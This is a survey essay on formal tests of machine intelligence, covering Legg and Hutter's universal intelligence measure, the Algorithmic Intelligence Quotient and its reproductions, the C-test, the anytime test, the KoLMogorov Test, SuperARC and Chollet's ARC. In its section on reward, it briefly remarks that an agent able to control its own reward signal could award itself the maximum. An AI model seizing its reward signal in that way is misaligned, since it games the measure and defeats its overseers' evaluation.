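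Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which a practical test can approximate. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. The comparison is a good defence of the definition, but it also means that evidence about real systems has to come from approximations, whose designers must choose a reference machine.

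### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, because one machine can run another's programs after reading a translation program of fixed length. For a string of a million bits, a translation program of a few hundred bits hardly matters. In the formula, however, complexity is in the exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

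Suppose the toy example used a machine with the rules of chess built in. Chess might then take 1 bit, the button environment 4 and the switching environment 5. The specialist would score about 0.53 and the generalist 0.11, although both agents behave as before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to 0. In one construction, they define a trap environment that gives no reward from then on if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and maximum reward from then on if it starts with any other. They then score agents using a machine that gives this trap nearly all the weight. AIXI, still using its original machine, scores close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

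A small change to the machine can leave AIXI with a very low score. Suppose the new machine describes the trap with a single bit and needs seven extra bits to run each program of the original machine. The trap then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/128. AIXI scores at most 0.008, and an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.5.

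Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some choice of reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They use an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. If this environment has enough weight, no other behaviour can score much higher.

One can object that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be regarded as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They discuss an attempt by Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how likely they are to simulate one another, given the lengths of the translation programs, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose that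 machine. The seven-bit example would probably meet this requirement anyway, since the trap is easy to describe once one knows AIXI's first action.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, though they expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may be true of machines chosen without any particular agent in mind, but it is an empirical expectation, and Leike and Hutter's results rule out a general proof of it. Changing the machine can reverse the order of the agents, so it is more than a change of units like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A claim that one agent is more universally intelligent than another therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the machine.

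One could also choose the machine to suit the world in which people will use the agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suggest that a moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, to give common real-world challenges more weight. This would help with a problem that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates with self-driving cars. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth, although AIXI would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving. But a machine with physics built in is harder to develop, and its designers would have to decide which features of the world to include, so the score would depend on their judgement, as a benchmark's score depends on its choice of items.

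### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and point out that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature and society. They also object that "simplicity" is vague. Kolmogorov complexity makes it precise only relative to a chosen machine, so much of the vagueness remains in that choice.

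Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can matter for computational reasons. They cite Sterkenburg, who defends Occam's razor in machine learning as a means to reliable learning from limited data, without assuming that the truth is simple. That defense concerns which hypotheses a learner should prefer. Legg and Hutter need a further step to justify how they weight the environments in which they grade the learner.

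In decision theory, the framework Dominitz and Manski prefer, one first lists the possible states of the world without saying how likely they are. One then discards every *dominated* option. An option is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Several options usually remain, and there is no uniquely best way to choose among them. In the toy example, neither agent dominates the other. A tester who cares about the worst case would choose the specialist, because its lowest reward is 0.3 and the generalist's is 0.1.

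These methods fail on the set of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is dominated there, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. Discarding dominated agents therefore eliminates none. Comparing worst cases doesn't help either, since some environments give no reward no matter what the agent does, so every agent has a worst case of zero. An earlier theorem showed that AIXI is undominated, and Hutter had counted this in its favour, but the same is true of every agent, including one that does nothing.

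A ranking over all computable environments therefore needs weights or some other restriction. Weights that favour simplicity have a partial mathematical defence. Only finitely many environments lie below any given level of complexity, so if the weights have a finite total, the environments above some level must together have almost none of it. This argument doesn't determine where that level is or justify halving the weight with each bit, so it doesn't answer Dominitz and Manski's objection to these particular weights. A tester could answer the objection in practice by restricting the environments to those that matter for some purpose, but this would make the measure less universal.

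### Reward without cost

The formula measures the reward an agent collects but not the computing power it uses. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves after a second's thought. Several definitions that Legg and Hutter survey include limited resources. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals.

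Legg and Hutter reply that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. They respond similarly to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If such a machine succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would not care how it did so.

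Their reply is reasonable for a definition of what an agent can achieve, but a buyer also has to pay for the computing. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) describes a variant by Ben Goertzel that divides performance by the resources used. Goertzel also lets the tester set the weights of both environments and goals, so agents can get credit for being adapted to particular settings. The original formula does account for one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns in fewer turns usually collects more reward. Chollet's later measure of skill acquisition makes learning efficiency central.

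Using reward as the only sign of success also limits what the score can measure. A capable system that pursues something other than the reward gets a low score, and an agent that could control its own reward signal could give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues the rewards. They built this function into the environment for simplicity.

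### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, run each one as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of turns and average the rewards:

AIQ = (1/N) × sum of the agent's average rewards in N randomly chosen programs

The formula has no explicit weights because random sampling already favors short programs. A particular 10-bit program, for example, comes up with probability 2^(−10) when bits are drawn at random. Legg and Veness therefore never have to compute a complexity, unlike the designers of the C-test and the anytime intelligence test, which grade tasks by complexity. Legg and Veness's method also differs slightly from the original definition, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight,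 while the definition counts only the shortest.

Legg and Veness adapted BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, for the reference machine. Its instructions move along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write and repeat. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol. On each turn the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness rescale the reward to between −100 and 100. For example, a program that copies the agent's latest action into the reward cell gives the highest reward for one particular action, which the agent has to discover.

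Some random programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg and Veness therefore discard any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in a single turn. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. They also discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, and they run each program with both settings so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Because this zero point is set by a convention about reward, an AIQ of 40 does not indicate twice the intelligence of an AIQ of 20.

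The samples include complex environments even though the sampling favors short programs. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than 20, because there are so many long programs, even though each one is very unlikely. Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible by a length of about 30.

They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. Random acts at random, and Freq favours the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation. Q(0) is the basic form, Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI that builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

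With 100,000 turns per program, the ranking from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because its complex model was slow to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score. Increasing its memory depth seemed to stop helping at eight, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

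The agents ranked in the expected order, which is some evidence that the approximation works, but all of them except Random and Freq came from a series of designs that researchers already regarded as successively more powerful. Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, though their results stayed qualitatively the same when they varied the number of symbols and the layout of the tape. They were somewhat encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked.

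### What the reproductions found

Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. His 2016 results give the difference between his best score for each agent and the original one, with a confidence interval:

| Agent | 1,000 turns | 10,000 turns | 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
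| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

On a scale from −100 to 100, the four simpler agents scored within 1.4 points of their original results at every run length, and the agents' ranking by best score stayed the same. MC-AIXI's scores differed more. Vadinský attributes this to the agent's settings, which Legg and Veness had not reported exactly.

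MC-AIXI's AIQ score depends heavily on its settings. He ran 840 configurations for 100,000 turns and got an average AIQ of 47.5. Configurations that looked only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and the others averaged 49.5. When he grouped the configurations by several settings at once, the group averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. An AIQ score therefore applies only to an agent with particular settings, and a fair comparison requires a compute-intensive search for good settings for every agent.

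Vadinský also contradicted one of the original robustness results. When he varied the number of action and observation symbols from 2 to 20, the order of the agents changed. All agents except Freq scored lower with more symbols, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He suspects that he had tuned the agents too closely to the standard five symbols. If so, better tuning might restore the original order. This modest change to the machine affected the ranking much less than Leike and Hutter's constructions did, but unlike them it was not designed to affect it. Varying the number of observation cells had little effect, except on MC-AIXI.

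In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, the published version of the study, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were also fairly small, which he thought might mean the environments were not complex enough. Some environments cannot separate good agents from bad ones at all, for instance when the reward depends only on chance. Even so, in a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he called AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available.

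Researchers have since applied the test to agents based on neural networks. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two neural-network methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training time, but their scores differed widely with little training. The two neural-network methods started lower than Q-learning, and Proximal Policy Optimisation learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. A single AIQ score at one run length would not have shown most of these differences. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

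There appears to be no published AIQ score for a current language model. A run at the original scale, with 10,000 programs and 100,000 turns each, would take a billion actions, and a language model would normally need a separate call for each one. A run with 1,000 programs and 1,000 turns each would take only a million, but its margins of error would be about three times as wide. The tester would also have to decide how to describe the task in the prompt and how much of the interaction history to include. The agents tested so far start each program knowing nothing and learn only from its rewards. A language model's score would also reflect knowledge from its training, possibly including knowledge of BF and of the test itself.

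## Tests graded by algorithmic complexity

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient uses complexity only to decide how often each environment appears. Other tests use it to measure how hard each item is. In human testing, an item's difficulty is usually the share of people who fail it, so it depends on who takes the test. A difficulty computed from the item itself would be the same for a child, an ape and a language model, and testers could calculate it before anyone took the test.

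### Letter series with a computed difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado proposed the first such test, the C-test, in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter published their formula. The test-taker sees a series of letters and has to give the next one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, reprint three of the items:

| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
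| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series. One runs backwards from a to z, y and x, and the other moves forwards two letters at a time. One rule that fits the third splits it into c-a-b, d-b-c-c and e-c-d-d. Each group starts one letter later than the last and repeats its final letter once more.

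The difficulty figures are values of a time-bounded complexity that Leonid Levin devised. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it also counts how long a program runs:

time-bounded complexity = smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the steps it takes), over all programs that print the series

Suppose a 30-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps. Its total is 30 + log₂(1,024) = 40. A 20-bit program could beat it only by finishing in fewer than 2^20 steps, about a million, so a tester can stop running it after that many. The tester doesn't need to know whether the program would ever halt, and the search for the best program is finite, though often very long.

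The measure can also be interpreted as difficulty. A solver that knows nothing about letter series could try every program, giving shorter ones more time. The work it does before reaching the right program grows roughly as 2 to the power of the complexity, so the item of difficulty 14 takes it about 2^5 = 32 times as much work as the item of difficulty 9.

Any finite series has many possible continuations. For example, one polynomial continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. Hernández-Orallo therefore had a computer generate the series and kept a series only if no other pattern of similar complexity to its simplest one also fitted every letter. This makes the answer harder to dispute and less dependent on the reference machine, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that it solves neither problem completely.

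People who took the test did worse on more complex items, which is good evidence that the computed difficulty reflects how hard people find them. Their scores also correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. This is weaker evidence that the test captures intelligence in general, because several IQ tests also contain letter or number series.

### A program with an average IQ

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program that could take IQ tests. It had fewer than 1,000 lines of code and began as a third-year student project. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain the idea behind it in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*: most IQ questions come in a small number of formats, such as filling in a missing number or finding a suffix that completes several words. The program was a "big switch", as Hernández-Orallo calls it, that covered only some of these formats.

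The program scored 108 on one established test, between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 59, 60 and 84 on three others. Its average over all twelve was 96, close to the human average of 100. These published scores are for IQ tests, but Hernández-Orallo accepts that simple programs can do very well on the C-test too. The result surprised him and Dowe, and they concluded that the C-test covers at most a part of intelligence.

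The computed difficulty assumes a solver that considers all possible programs. A programmer who knows the answer will be one of a few kinds of series can write a solver that considers only those. Even the harder items then need little search, although their complexity is unchanged.

Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers in 2011 to give their systems IQ tests. The full version of his challenge admitted only algorithms that nobody had specialised for the tests, and he suggested that experts assemble a special battery for machines. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, doubt that this would work. If a machine passed, the experts might be tempted to replace the battery with one that people pass and the machine fails, as websites do with the puzzles they use to keep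 out bots. Excluding specialised programs is sensible, but it means testers must know how a system was built before they can interpret its score.

### The anytime test

The C-test also doesn't measure how well a system acts. The test-taker predicts a letter, and nothing it does affects what comes next, so the test requires no planning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to apply the C-test's graded difficulty to interactive environments like Legg and Hutter's. Their *anytime test* is meant for any system, whatever its intelligence or speed, and gives a usable score whenever the tester stops.

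First they exclude environments that cannot distinguish between agents, such as one that always returns the same reward. At every point in the interaction, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a set number of moves. An agent may permanently reduce the rewards available to it, but its later actions must still affect its total. Draughts fails this requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would pass if a slow defeat scored better than a quick one.

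They then grade each environment by the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time to any action. The second term keeps out environments that would leave the agent waiting for hours.

The third step is to balance the rewards. If rewards are always positive, even an agent that acts at random keeps raising its total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let rewards range from −1 to 1, require that random behaviour earns zero on average, and score agents by average reward. In one example, an agent has three buttons, each under a cell. On every turn, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1, pressing the button under the black ball loses 1, and the third button does nothing. The environment chooses at random among four arrangements, two with the white ball on the left and none with the black ball there.

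| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press left | 1/2 |
| Always press middle | −1/4 |
| Always press right | −1/4 |
| Press at random | 0 |
| Press under the white ball | 1 |

An agent that ignores the balls can still get halfway to the maximum score by discovering that the left button is best, and an agent that learns the actual rule gets the maximum.

Finally, the test adapts to the agent's performance. It begins with very simple environments, then moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and back to simpler ones when it does badly. Computerised tests for people do the same, to avoid wasting time on items that are far too easy or too hard. The test also adapts the speed of interaction, and its estimate becomes more precise the longer it runs.

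Adapting the complexity also avoids choosing fixed weights. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight under Legg and Hutter's scheme, so a genius who was careless with simple things would score badly. But a test that starts with simple environments and moves up only after success could also keep that genius from reaching the harder ones.

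Including speed is more controversial, and Legg and Hutter left it out. Psychologists also distinguish tests of speed from tests of what someone can solve at all. They put intelligence tests in the second group, reasoning that some people would never solve the hardest problems however long they had. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that if speed is ignored, a slow exhaustive search could pass as intelligence. A single score that combines speed and ability cannot show whether an agent was slow or unable to solve the problems, so it would be better to report the two separately.

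### Humans against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in 2010 and 2011. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the project ultimately aimed for a practical way to measure higher animals, humans and machines on one scale. In *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) planned to give each kind of test-taker an interface that suited it. The test-takers were people and a Q-learning agent, the table-based learner also used in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient experiments.

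Humans and Q-learning received similar scores. Q-learning has no language or general knowledge and cannot transfer what it learns in one environment to the next, so a measure of general intelligence should put people far ahead. Hernández-Orallo called the outcome a "Popperian refutation", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being proved wrong. He thought the prototype was useful for comparing systems of the same type but did not reflect the real differences between humans and Q-learning.

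He thought the prototype might be at fault and listed its simplifications. It did not adapt to the test-taker. The patterns were simple, which may have left people little room to show what else they could do. The environments were free of noise, which especially helps an artificial agent, and contained no other agents, so social skills were useless. Test-takers also could not build on knowledge from earlier environments.

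Some of these are better excuses than others. A prototype with only simple patterns is a poor test of the adaptive design, which would have moved successful test-takers on to harder ones. But if noise affects people and machines differently, two environments of equal complexity are not equally hard for both, and complexity is not the common scale the project was looking for. Hernández-Orallo also compiled the list after seeing the result. To rescue the approach, someone would have to build a version without these faults, predict how much people should win by, and then run it.

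### Asking language models for short programs

Recent tests in this tradition return to sequences but require an explanation instead of the next symbol. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a language model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that produces it. Running the program shows whether it is correct, and its length shows how much the model has compressed the data.

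One example from Yoran and colleagues is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, that mixes arbitrary numbers with regular runs such as 110, 113, 116. The standard compression program gzip does not shorten it, because gzip works mainly by removing repetition. A program in a small language they designed reproduces the sequence in 320 bits, 181 of which list the arbitrary numbers.

Real sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia and human DNA, and were 128 bytes long. Synthetic ones came from running random programs in the paper's own language, and averaged 76 bytes. The test covered general models, which wrote Python, and a model with 8 billion parameters trained for the paper on a million synthetic examples. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program.

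| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5 | 35.6 | 0.1 or less |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4 | 15.0 | 0.1 or less |
| Speech, main features only | 83.8 | 29.6 | 0.1 or less |
| DNA | 50.3 | 24.8 | 0.1 or less |
| Text | 54.2 | 6.5 | 0.1 or less |
| Synthetic | 44.7 | 33.3 | 92.5 |

Yoran and colleagues inspected samples of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama and found that over 95% of those for real data just repeated the input, compared with about 20% for synthetic data. Accuracy on real data, where GPT-4o scored higher, therefore mostly measures whether a model can copy 128 numbers without error rather than find patterns in them. On every kind of data, these models' correct programs were longer on average than the gzip version of the sequence, even when the programs were also compressed with gzip. This is partly due to the scoring, since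 gzip is not designed for short Python programs.

Yoran and colleagues argue that the test cannot saturate, because nobody can compute the shortest program for real data and testers can always use longer sequences. But not knowing the shortest program also makes a low score hard to interpret. If a snippet of speech has no program much shorter than itself, no system can do much better than copying it, and nobody knows how many of the snippets are like this. Scores on the synthetic sequences are easier to interpret because each sequence comes with a program known to produce it.

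A model may also detect a pattern even if it fails to write a short program for it. A language model can compress data directly by predicting it. If it gives the next byte a probability of 1/4, a suitable code needs 2 bits for that byte. In the 74-byte example, this method takes 416 bits, far fewer than gzip, although the receiver needs a copy of the model to decode them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and AI systems have since become much better at writing code.

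### SuperARC and its zeros

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, which they submitted in 2025 and published in 2026, tested newer models. Their main score comes from 100 short sequences of zeros and ones. A model has to supply a formula that reproduces each sequence, and a correct answer falls into one of three classes. It may print the sequence, list the positions of the ones, or do neither, which they take as a sign that the model has understood the pattern. The score is

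score = A × (share with neither) + B × (share listing positions)/10 + C × (share printed)/100

A, B and C measure how well the answers in each class compress the sequences. Each is an average based on the hyperbolic tangent of a ratio, the sequence's relative complexity divided by the formula's. This value rises towards 1 as the formula gets simpler. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate complexity by running a very large number of tiny programs and counting how often they produce each short string, since simple strings appear more often. For longer strings, they split the string into short blocks and add up the blocks' values, adding only a small amount when a block repeats.

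The last column below leaves out the division by 10 and 100:

| | Neither | Positions | Printed | Wrong | Score | Undivided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Without the division, the model that only prints would come first with a score of 0.76, the hyperbolic tangent of 1, because a printed sequence is exactly as complex as itself. The few formulas from Claude 3.5 that did neither averaged 0.45, so by the complexity measure they compressed worse than plain copying. The ranking therefore depends on the penalties of 10 and 100, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose to discourage copying. That aim is reasonable, but the numbers do not come from algorithmic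 information theory.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have regressed, since GPT-5 scored zero after GPT-4.5 had scored 0.042. But GPT-4.5 earned all its points by listing positions, which they regard as a soft form of copying, so it had shown no pattern-finding on this test that GPT-5 could lose. Of the 28 language models, 15 got every sequence wrong. All 15 can print a short string of zeros and ones, so their scores more likely reflect how they understood the very brief prompt, or how their answers were checked, than the limit of their ability. When Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues redrew the sample of sequences many times, the scores barely changed, but a fault that affects every item would produce equally stable zeros.

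Comparing the models with the test's reference method, which scored a perfect 1.000, is no fairer. The same method also estimates the complexity, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that it excels "by design". They also left 90 whole-number sequences out of the main score. The models did much better on these, which the researchers attribute to memorised formulas for familiar sequences. They may be right, but newly invented whole-number sequences would have tested that explanation without discarding the items that favoured the models.

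### Whether complexity predicts difficulty

Complexity predicts difficulty almost by definition for a hypothetical solver that tries every program, and it also did so to some extent for people taking the C-test. In interactive environments the prediction works in only one direction, because a complex environment can still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment whose complex part an agent reaches only after one exact series of actions. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, an agent acting at random has less than one chance in a million of completing the series, and otherwise sees only simple behaviour.

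Sequences have a similar problem at the top of the scale, because a random string has the highest complexity for its length but no pattern to find. No system can predict its next symbol, and reproducing it takes only careful copying, so neither task shows how capable a system is. The C-test avoids such items by requiring a pattern that is clearly better than the alternatives, but the KoLMogorov Test has no such filter for real data.

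Language models tend to fail more as complexity rises. In SuperARC's coding experiment, ChatGPT's programs were correct more often for the simplest group of sequences than for the others. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on 8-bit speech fell from 47% for 16-byte sequences to 14% for 128-byte sequences. Longer sequences are usually more complex, but they also contain more numbers to copy. Most correct answers were copies, so the fall may have little to do with finding patterns. A cleaner experiment would keep the length fixed and vary only the complexity of the program that generates the sequence.

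A system's prior knowledge causes more problems for these tests. The specially trained model in the KoLMogorov Test solved twice as many synthetic sequences as GPT-4o, but almost none of the real ones that GPT-4o could at least copy. The sequences' complexity was the same for both models, so no single ordering by complexity can explain both models' results. Knowledge built into a programming language has a similar effect. ChatGPT's Mathematica programs copied less of the sequence at the middle level of complexity than at the lowest, because Mathematica has built-in commands for many well-known sequences.

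Knowledge of this kind acts like a change of reference machine, because a system needs only a short program to produce a pattern it already knows. For items this short, the resulting change in program length can be as large as the differences in difficulty that the test is meant to measure. A computed difficulty can therefore rank items for systems with roughly the same background, but a tester comparing a person with a language model also needs to know what each had learned before the test.

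## Efficiency at learning new skills

The specially trained model in the KoLMogorov Test did well on synthetic sequences because it was trained on a million similar ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argues that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills, and proposes to measure that instead. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test along with the definition. ARC now has three versions, and the best AI systems score above 95% on all of them.

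### How developers buy skill

Developers can hand-code the solutions, as with the short program that scored close to the human average on IQ tests. Chollet argues that the only intelligence in such cases is the engineer's.

Training data can have the same effect with less human insight. Chollet imagines a program that plays a video game using a table of situations, each paired with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and uses its response. A developer who can generate unlimited data can fill the table until the program plays at any desired level. The program's ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends only on how it judges similarity, which does not improve with more data.

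His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other tasks. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else.

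Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore defines intelligence relative to a *scope*, a chosen set of tasks, and recommends tasks that matter to humans.

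### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a learner trains on a task and produces a program, which then faces new situations from the same task. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the learner. The formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × sum over curricula of (probability × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))]

A task's value is how much the tester cares about it, and the required skill is the level that counts as solving it. A curriculum is one possible course of training. The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that reaches that skill half the time gets about half the credit.

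The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let H(solution) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and let H(solution | x) be the number of bits still needed to produce that program when x is already available. Then

priors = (H(solution) − H(solution | untrained learner)) / H(solution)

experience = sum over training steps of (H(solution | learner) − H(solution | learner and new data)) / H(solution)

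generalization difficulty = H(solution | untrained learner and shortest training solution) / H(solution)

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already contains. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives in training. Experience can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that comes from neither the learner's priors nor the simplest answer to the training examples. In one of Chollet's examples, the task is to label points on a line as true or false. The training data label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true, and a very short program that fits them is "true if the number is above zero". That program mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

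Suppose the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and three learners all reach the required skill every time. The value and the skill are both set to 1.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fast learner, the slow learner and the specialist would rank equally on a test of skill. The two learners start with the same 200 bits of the solution, but the slow one has to receive much of the rest several times, so its efficiency score is less than a third of the fast one's. The specialist needs the least training but has the lowest score, because its built-in knowledge increases the denominator and leaves at most a tenth of the solution to generalize.

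### What ARC puts in place of the formula

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. A tester would also need to know the probability of every possible curriculum and judge the value of each task.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore recommends a simpler comparison. Take systems that can learn the same tasks, fix the skill they must reach and make sure that their priors are similar. The system that needs less experience is then the more intelligent one. ARC tries to meet these conditions by design:

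| Term | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Puzzles on coloured grids | Games on a coloured grid |
| Priors | Limited to basic knowledge, assumed equal | The same |
| Experience | Fixed at a few examples per puzzle | Number of actions, compared with people |
| Generalization difficulty | Not measured; puzzles meant to be new to developers | Not measured; games meant to be new to developers |
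| Skill | Share of puzzles solved | Levels completed |

The basic knowledge comes from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which describes what people know from birth. This knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and elementary geometry. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled the list and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

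### From puzzles to games

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Since everyone sees the same few examples, the score measures performance with experience held fixed and doesn't show how much experience a system needs. In 2019, Chollet listed the all-or-nothing scoring among ARC's weaknesses and suggested measuring how much feedback a test-taker needs before it can reliably solve a puzzle.

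ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for an unusually long time. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year the winning entry in a public competition reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test, and OpenAI's o3 then scored much higher by reasoning at length before answering. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2. The format was the same, but people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later scored 91.25%.

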